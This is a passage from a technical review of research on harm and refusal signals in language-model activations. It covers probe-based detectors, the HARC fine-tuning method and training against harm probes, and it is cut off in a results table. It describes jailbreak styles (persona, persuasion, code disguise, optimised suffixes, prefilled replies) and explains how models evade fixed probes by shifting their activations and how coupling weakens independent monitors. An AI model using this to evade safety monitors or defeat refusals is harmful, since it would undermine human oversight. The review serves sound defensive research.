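| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each AUC compares the two requests that a model refused with the two it answered, which makes four pairs. The shared score ranks A's refusals higher in three pairs, so $\pi_{AB}$ is 0.75. It ranks B's refusals higher in only one, so $\pi_{BA}$ is 0.25 and $\Pi$ is 0. A test on A alone would have suggested that this score follows A's refusals, although the score contains nothing specific to A. With the models' own scores, $\pi_{AB}$ is 1, $\pi_{BA}$ is 0.75 and $\Pi$ is 0.75, so these scores follow each model's own behaviour.

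In practice, even a pure measure of the plan has a $\Pi$ well below 1. The probability that a model's first word opens a refusal had a $\Pi$ of 0.45 to 0.49, partly because the refusal labels came from matching phrases in the full reply and were noisy. A $\Pi$ near 0 does not prove that a measure reflects only judgment, since a plan common to all models would also cancel out.

### What 38 readers follow, and what they catch

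Mishra and colleagues tested 15 open instruct models of up to 32 billion parameters with 38 readers. Each reader combined a scoring method with a token position and a training set. The scoring methods included Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and refusal directions.

The readers were largely independent of refusal at the last instruction token. On reworded requests, all 19 of them had a $\Pi$ between 0.05 and 0.15, including those built as refusal directions. Moving Latent Guard from the last instruction token to the last template token raised its $\Pi$ from 0.05 to 0.42. These results support Zhao and colleagues' separation of the two positions and cover many more models.

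A harm signal that is independent of refusal is of little use if it misses harmful requests, so Mishra and colleagues also measured detection. They used 1,712 harmful requests with surface rewording, persuasive framing or attack wrappers, and 536 harmless requests with attack wrappers or alarming words. Because any detector can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall, they set each reader's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model itself refused, which was 4.5% for the median model. The figures below are medians over the 15 models, and the trained classifiers had 2,000 examples of each class.

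| Detector | What it reads | AUC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | | | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, original recipe | Last instruction token | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe | Last instruction token | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Word-count classifier (TF-IDF) | Text only | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text only | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text only | 0.81 | 39.5% |
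| Latent Guard, moved | Last template token | 0.78 | 43.9% |

The word-count classifier weights words and word pairs by how rare they are. The sentence-embedding classifier works on a vector from a small separate text model. Neither uses the chat model's activations, yet the word-count classifier ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard in all 15 models, and the sentence-embedding classifier roughly matched the linear probe.

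The template-token reader caught 44% against 32% for refusal, which looks like a real advantage. Those are separate medians, though, and the median gain within a model was only 7.4 points. Mishra and colleagues split the gain into two parts, with $\hat\pi$ as the share of harmful requests the model refused, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ and $h_{\text{ans}}$ as the shares the reader flagged among refused and answered ones:

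$$\Delta = -\hat\pi(1-h_{\text{ref}}) + (1-\hat\pi)\,h_{\text{ans}}$$

With the median values of 0.32, 0.94 and 0.18, the reader loses about 2 points on refused requests and gains about 12 on answered ones. But when an outside language model labelled 135 of these "answers" from three models, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals that the phrase list missed, so much of the gain comes from these.

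Training the template-token probes on more harm labels made them worse. The linear probe went from 8.2 points above refusal with 100 examples per class to 2.5 points below it with 2,000, while its $\Pi$ fell from 0.25 to 0.12. A probe that detected harm should have improved with more examples. Across all 38 readers, those with a $\Pi$ of 0.18 or less had median gains over refusal of at most 3 points, and those with a $\Pi$ of 0.25 or more had median gains of 4 to 10 points. No reader was both independent of refusal and clearly better than it.

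### If the signal knows only the wording

These results suggest an objection to repairing the link between recognising harm and refusing. If the independent harm signal carries no information beyond a request's wording, making refusal depend on it should do little to improve refusal of reworded requests, because rewording weakens the signal too.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found independent evidence for this using 647 harmful requests, each written in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. For the 284 requests that it refused when direct but answered when indirect, the harm reading at the last instruction token was lower in the indirect version by 2.4 times the standard deviation for ordinary harmless prompts. At a threshold that flagged 1% of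 those harmless prompts, Latent Guard caught 66% of the indirect requests that the model refused but only 24% of those it answered. Even if the model had refused every request that Latent Guard flagged, it would still have answered most of the latter group.

The objection is strong against Latent Guard as published, but it doesn't rule out a better signal. The wording of requests contains far more information than the small text classifiers extract. Mishra and colleagues also tried Jev, a commercial classifier of undisclosed size from TypeSafe, which reads only the text, and it caught 66.8% of the harmful requests at the matched rate. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, another text-only classifier, on all three versions of harmful and harmless requests. This raised the share it caught of held-out indirect requests that Gemma answered from 24% to 89%. The classifiers and their training data seem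 to limit detection in these studies more than the text does.

The pooled figures also obscure a case where a repair could help. Under persuasive framing, models refused only 4.7% of harmful requests, while most of Mishra and colleagues' activation readers caught more, up to 26% at the instruction token. Models refused 64.8% when the rewording was superficial, such as slang or misspelling. Because a repair can add to the refusals a model already makes, its signal must catch requests the model misses, without unacceptable drawbacks, but needn't beat refusal overall. Mishra and colleagues did not test such a combination. However, a linear probe with 2,000 examples per class ranked persuasively framed requests better than the embedding classifier in all 15 models, by 0.11 AUC, so the activations held useful information about these requests that the embeddings lacked.

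Probes trained on 2,000 examples per class also seem to be an exception, because they caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful requests than refusal did when only harmless requests with alarming words counted as false alarms. But the linear probe at the instruction token had mostly moved its false alarms to another kind of harmless request. At the same threshold, it flagged 59% of harmless requests in attack wrappers, while the models refused 4%.

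The study's phrase matching undercounts refusals, so better labels would make the instruction-token readers look worse against refusal. But the study tested only fairly simple readers at two positions, and its rewordings had no separate group for encoded, code-disguised or translated requests. A chat model may understand such requests when a small text classifier cannot, so activations could have a larger advantage there. This is a guess, especially since Chua and colleagues found almost no harm signal for code-disguised requests in Llama.

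### Why Latent Guard first looked better

Zhao and colleagues' favourable results mostly reflect their choice of thresholds and harmless test requests. Mishra and colleagues reproduced the pattern when they set thresholds on plain harmless requests. Their linear probe then flagged 72% of the persuasively framed harmful requests that models had answered, and 79% of those in attack wrappers. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded requests, while the models refused only 4.5% of them.

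Latent Guard's own threshold did little better than chance at separating harmful from harmless requests in the same attack wrappers. Its miss rate on harmful requests and its false-positive rate on harmless ones added up to between 0.78 and 0.96, compared with 1 for random flagging and 0.50 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard's poor results on persuasion also come largely from its threshold, since its verdict changed on most persuasively framed requests but its ranking of them barely changed.

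Mishra and colleagues also qualified the earlier finding that models refuse less without the template tokens. When they repeated the test on 18 models, mostly incoherent text replaced the lost refusals, and compliance did not rise. The drop in refusals is therefore weak evidence that refusal forms at those tokens, although the group's disagreement tests still support a difference between the two positions.

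Harmless requests on the same topics are an even harder test. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained harm directions on standard harmful and harmless requests in five models, two of which had altered refusal behaviour. He then tested the directions on 70 matched pairs, each containing a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic and in a similar form. The AUC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original thresholds, the directions flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of their harmless partners.

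Text classifiers with the same training fell to 0.54 and 0.57, so the activations still held information beyond vocabulary. When trained on matched pairs, activation classifiers reached at least 0.98 and text-only classifiers reached 0.91 to 0.96. Training on matched pairs recovers most of the distinction, but much of it is available from the text alone.

### One direction or several

A single harm direction can also miss some kinds of harm. In Qwen2 7B, Zhao and colleagues found that the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of only 0.6 with the harm directions for other categories, while its refusal direction averaged 0.89 with their refusal directions. They then tried to make the model judge requests in that category harmless by subtracting harm directions from its activations. The category's own direction worked in 100% of cases, the direction for political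 campaigning in 32%, and the average direction over all categories in 52%.

Park and colleagues removed general harm from the direction for each of 11 categories, and the remainders show what one general direction leaves out. Each category had 100 matched pairs, such as a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. The remainders for hate and adult content strongly raised judged harm in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. Those for malware, fraud and the other categories had little or no effect, so they seem to represent the topic more than the harm. The ranking of categories was nearly the same in every model (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97).

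One general direction may therefore be enough for fraud or malware, but it leaves out part of the signal for hate and adult content. The simplest remedy is to broaden the training examples. On a set of moderation examples, Latent Guard in Qwen2 caught 21.5% of sexual content and 39.5% of hate. After Zhao and colleagues added about 50 examples from the same set, it caught 94.1% and 91.9%. These figures cover only unsafe text, so part of the improvement may come from flagging more text overall, including safe text.

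Whether a richer signal can affect refusal may depend on the model. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped progressively more moral content between matched requests in OLMo-3, swapping more than a single harm direction had little further effect on refusal. In Llama, refusal responded to broader moral content.

### A procedure for choosing the signal

1. Start at the last instruction token. Calculate $\Pi$ against at least one other model on requests where the two disagree, and be suspicious of any reader at 0.25 or above. If you need a template-token reading, use the first 40% of the layers, because Mishra and colleagues found that the plan enters after that. If the developer released a base model, try the probe there too. Weng and colleagues could already decode harm in base models, and a signal that exists before post-training is unlikely to be just a trained refusal.

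2. Collect around 2,000 training examples per class, from every category of harm the repair should cover. Include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones it refuses. With the original 200 examples, a linear probe learned almost exactly the difference of means, with a cosine of 0.999, so training it added almost nothing.

3. Match the harmless examples to the harmful ones in topic, form and disguise, and keep both halves of a pair on the same side of the training split. Karne's classifier shows what happens otherwise. With indirect wording only on the harmful side, it flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests, and adding harmless versions in the same styles cut this to 1.1%. Ready-made sets of harmless requests that sound harmful can backfire. When he added 1,350 from one such set, detection of persuasive attacks fell from 36% to 3.5%, apparently because the classifier learned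 that indirect, risky-sounding text is safe.

4. Choose the layer on held-out matched and disguised requests, since plain ones give nearly perfect scores at many layers. A single layer can also beat an average over all of them. With 2,000 examples per class, Mishra and colleagues raised the AUC on reworded requests from 0.65 to 0.74 by reading the difference of means at one layer, and to 0.81 by learning the weights.

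5. Train a word-count classifier and a sentence-embedding classifier on the same examples, and compare all three on each disguise and category. Set thresholds on harmless disguised requests, at the model's own false-refusal rate, and have a judge read the full replies to decide which were refusals. If the activations do no better than the text classifiers on a disguise, improve the training data before tying refusal to the signal.

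## Fine-tuning that ties the harm and refusal directions together

An obvious repair for a model that recognises harm but fails to refuse is coupling, which means training its harm and refusal signals to rise and fall together. The most direct attempt is HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), which Chua and colleagues at Microsoft, Tsinghua University and Southeast University released in July 2026. It greatly reduces harmful replies under most of the attacks they tried, and in the smaller models it does this without increasing refusals of harmless requests overall. However, the harm signal may not cause the new refusals, because the training does not require it to.

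### The procedure

1. Extract the four directions, two from the request and two from the reply. The request-side harm and refusal directions both contrast 300 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, with 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The reply-side directions come from the model's replies to these requests.

2. Score every layer except those at either end of the network. A layer scores highly if harm and refusal point in different directions there, while the request-side and reply-side versions of each concept agree:

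$$\text{score} = \big(1-|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{refusal}})|\big)\big(1-|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{reply}}, v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{reply}})|\big)\,|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{reply}})|\,|\cos(v_{\text{refusal}}, v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{reply}})|$$

   Train on the two best layers at first, and increase this to four over the first 1,000 steps.

3. Take a batch with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. For each request, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harm direction, and let $p_{\text{refusal}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. The losses for harmful and harmless requests are

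$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{refusal}})$$

4. Apply the same two losses to the average activation over the first 32 reply tokens, using the reply-side directions.

5. Add a KL anchor on harmless replies, and a term that trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests. The anchor has ten times the weight of any other term:

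$$L = L_{\text{request}} + L_{\text{reply}} + 10\,L_{\text{KL}} + L_{\text{refusal text}}$$

6. Update the LoRA matrices and continue for 4,000 steps. Every 200 steps, extract fresh directions from the partly trained model, blend them with the old ones and score the layers again:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{normalise}(0.7\,v_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{fresh}})$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, this trains 84 million added parameters, about 1% of the model, on a single H200 GPU.

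Three of these choices affect what the method can achieve. First, the limit on which layers can be chosen may have determined the choice as much as the layer score did. HARC trained layers 25 to 28 of 32 in Llama and layers 21 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, in both cases the last four layers that the procedure allows. The score can also favour a layer where harm and refusal are less distinct. In Qwen, its last three factors multiply to 0.58 × 0.19 × 0.10 = 0.011 at layer 12 and to 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.30 = 0.029 at layer 27. The product is higher at layer 27 because the reply-side harm and refusal directions each agree more with their request-side counterparts, even though they are closer to each other there.

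Second, the target directions change during training. The original directions lose 30% of their weight at each blend, so they retain about 17% after five blends and less than 0.1% after twenty. By the end, the model is training towards directions taken almost entirely from its own altered activations. Updating the directions keeps the loss relevant to the current model, but what the "harm direction" represents can drift.

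Third, the reply-side harm direction may be a poor measure of whether the model recognises that it is writing something harmful. The reply-side refusal direction points from harmful replies towards refusals, and at layer 27 its cosine with the reply-side harm direction is 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Because both cosines are positive, refusals must on average lie further along the harm direction than harmful replies do, perhaps because refusals mention harm.

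The reply-side loss may also fail to directly teach the model to stop partway through a harmful answer, which was the reason for adding it. Chua and colleagues describe pairing harmful training requests with refusals, and they mention no harmful replies at this stage. If the loss uses those refusals, it strengthens the two readings while the model is already refusing.

### What the loss rewards

Take an invented harmful request that gives the model a character to play and then asks for help with a burglary. Suppose that the harm reading is 0.45 and that the persona has pushed the refusal reading down to −0.10. The loss is

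$$\max(0,\, 0.5-0.45) + \max(0,\, 0.5+0.10) = 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65$$

Almost all of it comes from the refusal reading, so training mainly raises that reading. If later updates bring the readings to 0.50 and 0.35, the loss falls to 0.15. This looks like the right kind of repair, because the model already registered the harm and now moves towards refusing.

Suppose the model had missed the harm, with a harm reading of 0 and the same refusal reading of −0.10. The loss would be 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10. The refusal part is still 0.60, and raising the refusal reading by 0.1 still reduces the loss by 0.1. The push towards refusal therefore depends on the label in the training data and the current refusal reading, but not on the harm reading. The loss separately requires harmful requests to produce a high harm reading and a high refusal reading, and a model can meet both requirements without using one signal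 to produce the other.

Chua and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the training enforces coupling "indirectly", through repeated updates and recomputed directions rather than within any single step.

### Results on the smaller models

Chua and colleagues tested HARC on 100 harmful requests for each of four attacks: rewording, persuasion, nested fiction and code disguise. The attack success rate they report is an average judge score, not the share of attacks that succeeded. A reply that gives only general information without endorsing the request still scores 0.25 out of 1, so an average of 0.092 could come from about 9 fully harmful replies in 100 or about 37 vague ones.

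They compared HARC with six alternatives, including the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses HARC's training data without its special losses. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Circuit Breakers and RepBend change the model's internal representation of harmful requests. CAST adds a refusal vector while the model is running, but only when a certain condition is detected. Each cell shows the result for Llama 3.1 8B first and Qwen2.5 7B second. The harmless requests come from XSTest and CoCoNot, and capability is the average score on five general tests.

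| Method | Attack score | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 / 0.632 | 10.9% / 9.1% | 7.4% / 9.4% | 0.668 / 0.714 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.157 / 0.257 | 23.9% / 33.9% | 27.5% / 40.9% | 0.647 / 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.067 / 0.324 | 48.8% / 16.5% | 22.1% / 15.4% | 0.645 / 0.703 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 / 0.509 | 11.3% / 5.7% | 5.4% / 8.1% | 0.666 / 0.701 |
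| RepBend | 0.078 / 0.019 | 87.8% / 100% | 80.5% / 100% | 0.551 / 0.462 |
| CAST | 0.355 / 0.589 | 28.3% / 12.6% | 26.2% / 13.4% | 0.559 / 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092 / 0.133 | 3.5% / 2.6% | 8.1% / 4.2% | 0.670 / 0.717 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 / 0.260 | 10.0% / 5.7% | 19.5% / 9.4% | 0.660 / 0.711 |

HARC has the best overall balance, especially on Qwen. Some alternatives have lower attack scores but refuse far more harmless requests. RepBend refused every harmless request on Qwen, so its low attack score there is not evidence of better judgment. This also suggests that the retrained version suited that model poorly. On Llama, Circuit Breakers comes close to HARC. It has a slightly higher attack score, fewer refusals on CoCoNot and almost the same capability.

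On Llama, adding DPO after HARC nearly eliminates harmful replies but more than doubles refusals on CoCoNot. It makes Qwen more vulnerable than it is with HARC alone.

Every row in this table comes from a single training run. Chua and colleagues repeated HARC with three random seeds on each model and found little variation, so its results seem stable. They did not repeat the other methods, so small differences between rows could be due to chance.

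A more important gap is that the behavioural tests leave out persona framing, the attack that best fits the method. In the paper's analysis, this attack gave the clearest case of a model that registers harm but doesn't refuse. After HARC training, persona-framed requests moved into the same region of the harm and refusal readings as plain harmful ones. The tests of over-refusal also use only plain harmless requests, so they would not show it if HARC made the model refuse harmless requests in an attack format much more often.

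### Which part of the training does the work

Comparing HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data doesn't isolate the contribution of the coupling loss, although Chua and colleagues say it does because the data is shared. The fine-tuned baseline also lacks the KL anchor, and it trains on the text of harmless replies, whereas HARC only anchors the model's behaviour on them.

An ablation, which removes parts of the training one at a time, provides a better control. One version keeps the refusal text and the KL anchor but drops all the losses on the harm and refusal directions. The attack scores here are averages across rewording, persuasion and code-disguise attacks.

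| Training | Llama attack score | Llama XSTest refused | Qwen attack score | Qwen XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal text and KL anchor | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| With request-side losses added | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| With reply-side losses added | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| Full HARC | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

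Comparing full HARC with the second row isolates the effect of the direction losses, which roughly halve the attack score on both models. Chua and colleagues report no repeated runs for the ablations, but the benefit is probably real because the differences are large and HARC varied little between seeds.

Most of HARC's reduction in over-refusal comes from moving from ordinary fine-tuning to the version with the KL anchor, which accounts for 85% of the drop in XSTest refusals on Llama and 78% on Qwen. The direction losses reduce refusals further, but on Llama the difference between 6.5% and 3.5% is only about seven requests.

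In the same comparison, the KL anchor seems to preserve capability with or without the direction losses. On Qwen, average capability across four tests rises from 0.639 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.727 with the KL anchor, and full HARC scores 0.726. This casts doubt on Chua and colleagues' argument that HARC preserves capability because it confines its changes to the two dimensions of harm and refusal and leaves the rest of the residual stream largely alone. The direction losses measure only those two dimensions, but the LoRA matrices change attention and MLP weights throughout the model.

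Training at both positions also matters less than the theory predicts. Full HARC does not get a better attack score than the request-side version on either model, and its main advantage is lower over-refusal on Qwen. Under the theory, reply-side training should matter most if an attack hides harm in the request. Reworded requests should be such a case in Llama, where they have a negative harm reading. Yet adding only the request-side losses cut the rewording score from 0.180 to 0.080, while adding only the reply-side losses cut it to 0.110.

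The ablations also leave open the central question of whether HARC's success depends on the harm direction, because every version with request-side losses pushes up both the harm reading and the refusal reading. If a version that pushed up only the refusal reading worked equally well, the harm direction would be irrelevant to that success, and HARC would be a more precise way of training refusal. Testing such a version is the most useful missing experiment, and it needs only a small change to the loss.

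### Larger models

Chua and colleagues also applied HARC to Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The table gives each figure before and after training.

| Model | Attack score | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 0.793 → 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% | 0.798 → 0.785 |

The reduction in harmful replies carries over well to the larger models. In Llama, the scores for rewording, persuasion and nested fiction all fall below 0.01, and most of the remaining harmful replies come from code disguise. But unlike the smaller models, both larger ones refuse more harmless requests after fine-tuning. Qwen's refusals on CoCoNot rose more than fivefold, which makes it hard to accept Chua and colleagues' description of over-refusal as "close to baseline" there.

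They report no repeated runs, alternative methods or ablations at this scale, so it is unknown whether the direction losses still improve on training with only refusal text and the KL anchor, or whether a different anchor weight would prevent the extra refusals.

### Does refusal now depend on harm?

The main internal evidence for HARC is that the cosine between the harm and refusal directions rises in the layers it trains and stays higher afterwards. Reworded and persona-framed requests also move closer to plain harmful ones along both directions. These changes show that training reshaped the model's activations, but it could have produced them by shifting activations along each direction separately, without making refusal depend on recognising harm.

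The order of computation also limits how the link could work. At a given layer, the last template token can contain only what attention gathered from the user's text at earlier layers. The harm reading at layer 27 therefore can't affect the refusal reading at the same layer, only at the few layers that follow. In Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, Zhao and colleagues found that adding the harm direction induced refusal most often at layer nine. HARC raises the harm reading at layers 25 to 28, long after the layer where the harm signal seems to have the most influence.

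Training could still make refusal depend on the harm signal by accident. The LoRA matrices in earlier layers also change, and using an existing harm signal is an easy way to produce the refusals that lower the loss. But ordinary training on refusal text could create the same dependence. Testing whether HARC increases it requires changing the harm signal and measuring the effect on refusal, as Reblitz-Richardson did by swapping activations between matched requests. Chua and colleagues released the trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so other researchers could run this test without repeating the training.

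HARC may work less well on models that reason before answering. Reblitz-Richardson found that GPT-OSS can recognise a request as harmful and still conclude in its reasoning that it should not refuse. HARC trains readings at the end of the request and over the first 32 tokens of the reply, so long reasoning could undo the effect before the answer begins. Chua and colleagues tested only models that answer directly.

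It would be possible to train the dependence more explicitly. During training, one could add the harm direction to some harmless requests and reward refusal only while the direction is present. The words of the request would be the same with and without it, so the model could not rely on them to decide. With $x$ as a harmless request and $\alpha$ as the strength of the added direction, the extra term would be

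$$L_{\text{dependence}} = -\log p\big(\text{refusal text} \mid x,\; h + \alpha v_{\text{harm}}\big)$$

The KL anchor would keep the model's normal answer when the direction is absent. This suggestion is untested, and the model might learn to respond to the artificial change in its activations rather than to the weaker harm signal in real requests. Any version would also need testing on real harmful requests.

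### Losing an independent check

Even when coupling works, it can make successful attacks harder to detect. While the harm and refusal signals are separate, the harm signal can show that a model is about to answer a request it recognises as harmful. If the two directions merge, the harm signal partly measures refusal, and an attack that suppresses one will tend to suppress the other. Chua and colleagues present this as an advantage, because an attacker must then overcome both signals.

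Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and a harm monitor misses 20%. If the misses are independent, only 2% of harmful requests get past both. If the monitor misses every request that the model fails to refuse, 10% get past both, the same as with no monitor.

The defence in *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) uses the refusal direction as its harm score, so a disguise that suppresses that direction also lowers the score. The defence flags text that scores more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, which should leave about 97.5% of harmless prompts unflagged. To limit the effect of disguises, it tries averaging the scores of several extracts from the request and the reply that relate to the user's intention. This may recover a signal the disguise concealed, but the extracts still have to activate a refusal direction.

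It is uncertain how much independence HARC removes, because a higher cosine between the two directions does not necessarily mean that the harm and refusal signals fail on the same requests. The directions changed little in the layers before those HARC trained, so a monitor that reads earlier layers might remain useful. In Llama, however, the two directions were already most alike around layer 12, so each layer would need its own check. A good way to do this would be to run Mishra and colleagues' disagreement test before and after HARC training.

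HARC's changes are in a LoRA adapter, so an operator can also switch the adapter off, read the harm signal from the original model, and switch the adapter on again to generate the reply. The signal would then be unaffected by HARC's training, though it would still miss any harms the original model doesn't recognise. This method requires processing each request twice, and if the adapter has been merged into the model, it works only if the operator has also kept the original weights.

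### Other ways to connect harm and refusal

Several other methods also start from the separation between harm and refusal but do not put a harm direction in the fine-tuning loss. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) aims to protect code-writing models from later harmful fine-tuning. It cites evidence that models can retain information about harm after they stop refusing, and its method preserves and strengthens the refusals themselves. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) train refusal to survive the removal of a refusal direction. All three methods could produce more reliable refusals, but like HARC, they have no term that makes refusal depend on harm.

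*SafeSwitch* (2025) makes refusal depend on an internal signal. A separate small neural network, or probe, reads the model's activations and predicts whether its reply will be unsafe. If so, the probe activates a separately trained version of the model's output layer that favours refusal. The probe is trained on labels for whether the reply is harmful, not the request. A harmful request that the model is going to refuse therefore counts as safe, so the signal combines recognition of harm with a prediction of what the model will do.

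*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) is a closer example of refusal following a harm signal. Across three models and 23 languages, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in languages with plenty of training data to 43.9% in those with little. A harm direction from the well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource ones, but scores along it were lower overall. The paper proposes a repair that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains a simple classifier on activations from the well-resourced languages and adjusts the classifier's threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language.

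That shift in scores could also be a problem for HARC, because even if coupling made refusal follow the harm signal perfectly, a weaker signal in Tamil or Punjabi would lead to weaker refusal. A separate classifier can correct for this with a lower threshold in those languages, but HARC uses the same required reading of 0.5 for every harmful training request and has no adjustment for languages missing from its training data.

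A separate probe makes it clear which signal triggers refusal, but anyone running open weights can leave the probe out. HARC's changes can be part of the weights, so they are harder to inspect but stay with the model. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was still enough to undo them.

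## Fine-tuning against a harm probe

HARC pushes requests labelled harmful towards refusal, whether or not the model represents them as harmful. A harm probe can supply the training signal instead. The model writes a reply, the probe scores the activations that produced it, and training adjusts the weights to lower the score. Training then depends on the model's own representation of harm, and nobody has to write example refusals.

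In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen applied this to two models that freely answered harmful requests. The models kept giving harmful replies if the probe stayed fixed. When the researchers kept refitting it, harmful replies largely disappeared, but the models still hardly ever refused. They treated the request as harmless, changed the subject or produced broken text. An earlier version for the ICML 2026 conference, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, reported the same main result.

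### How the training works

The two starting models were Llama 3 8B Instruct, abliterated to remove its refusals, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which its developers never trained to refuse. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe can instil safe behaviour where refusal is missing, which is a different problem from repairing a model that refuses plain requests but answers disguised ones.

1. Fit the probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. Run them through the model and record the activation $h$ at layer 19 for every reply token. Each token takes the label of its whole reply. A linear probe computes $z(h) = w \cdot h + b$, and the fit aims for a score of at least 1 on harmful tokens and at most −1 on harmless ones.

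2. Give the current model 8 harmful and 8 harmless prompts from a separate collection. It writes a reply of up to 256 tokens to each, and the probe scores every token.

3. Update the LoRA matrices to reduce the loss, where $T$ is the number of reply tokens, $K$ is the number of probes and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL anchor:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\; 1 + z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

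4. Either leave the probe as it is or refit it to the changed model, using the same BeaverTails replies. Repeat from step 2 for 50 rounds.

The first part of the loss is a hinge loss. With a single probe, a token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, a token that scores −0.5 adds 0.5, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. This part therefore penalises only tokens that the probe classifies as harmful or nearly so.

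The KL anchor is important in this kind of training. In *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, an experiment that trained models to lie in detectable ways, early runs without a KL term quickly left the model unable to write coherent text.

The ETH and Tübingen researchers also tried 16 probes together, counting a token as harmless only if all 16 score it as harmless. The harmless region is therefore a many-sided shape, or polytope. During fitting, only one probe has to flag each harmful token, so different probes can learn to detect different kinds of harm. In a non-linear version, the probes take $\mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + e)$ as input instead of $h$. This learned transformation sets negative values to zero and gives the probes curved boundaries. The researchers thus had four detectors, using either one probe or 16, each in a linear and a non-linear version.

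### Why a fixed probe fails

Suppose the model's activations have one dimension and the probe's score is the activation itself. Two harmful replies score 2 and 3, and two harmless ones score −2 and −3. Training could lower the loss by changing what the model writes, or by subtracting 4 from every activation without changing the text.

| | Harmful replies | Harmless replies | Average hinge loss | Gap between the means |
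|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2, 3 | −2, −3 | 1.75 | 5 |
| After subtracting 4 | −2, −1 | −6, −7 | 0 | 5 |

The loss is now zero, but the model still writes the same harmful replies. The two groups are exactly as far apart as before, and only the boundary is in the wrong place. A network can make a shift like this easily, because later layers need only ignore or undo the constant. The KL anchor does little to prevent it because it penalises changes in the output, not in the activations.

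Nearly the same thing happened in the real models. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero for both models and every detector, but the average harmfulness score on 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe's average score fell for both harmful and harmless replies until the harmful average crossed the boundary. In Llama, much of this drop came within the first five rounds. A new linear probe, fitted after training against the frozen one, still separated harmful from harmless replies, with an AUC of 0.88 in Mistral (0.88 before training) and 0.90 in Llama (0.89 before).

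### What refitting changes

In the one-dimensional example, refitting the probe moves its boundary to match the shifted activations. The new probe adds 4 to the activation and halves the result, so it scores the harmful replies at 1 and 1.5 and the harmless ones at −1 and −1.5. The average loss goes back up to 1.125. Shifting the activations again would lower the loss only until the next refit, whereas giving a harmless reply keeps it low.

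The researchers refitted the probe after each round in one of two ways. An updated probe continues from its current weights, while a retrained probe starts from scratch. The table shows how harmful the models' replies were on 40 requests from another set, ClearHarm, with Mistral's results first and Llama's second. In the suffix test, an algorithm searches for odd text to append to the request. In the prefill test, the attacker supplies the opening words of the reply.

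| Training | Plain request | Optimised suffix | Prefilled reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.52 / 0.34 | 0.77 / 0.72 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.03 | 0.66 / 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 / 0.59 | 0.30 / 0.08 | 0.27 / 0.76 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 / 0.53 | 0.37 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.41 |
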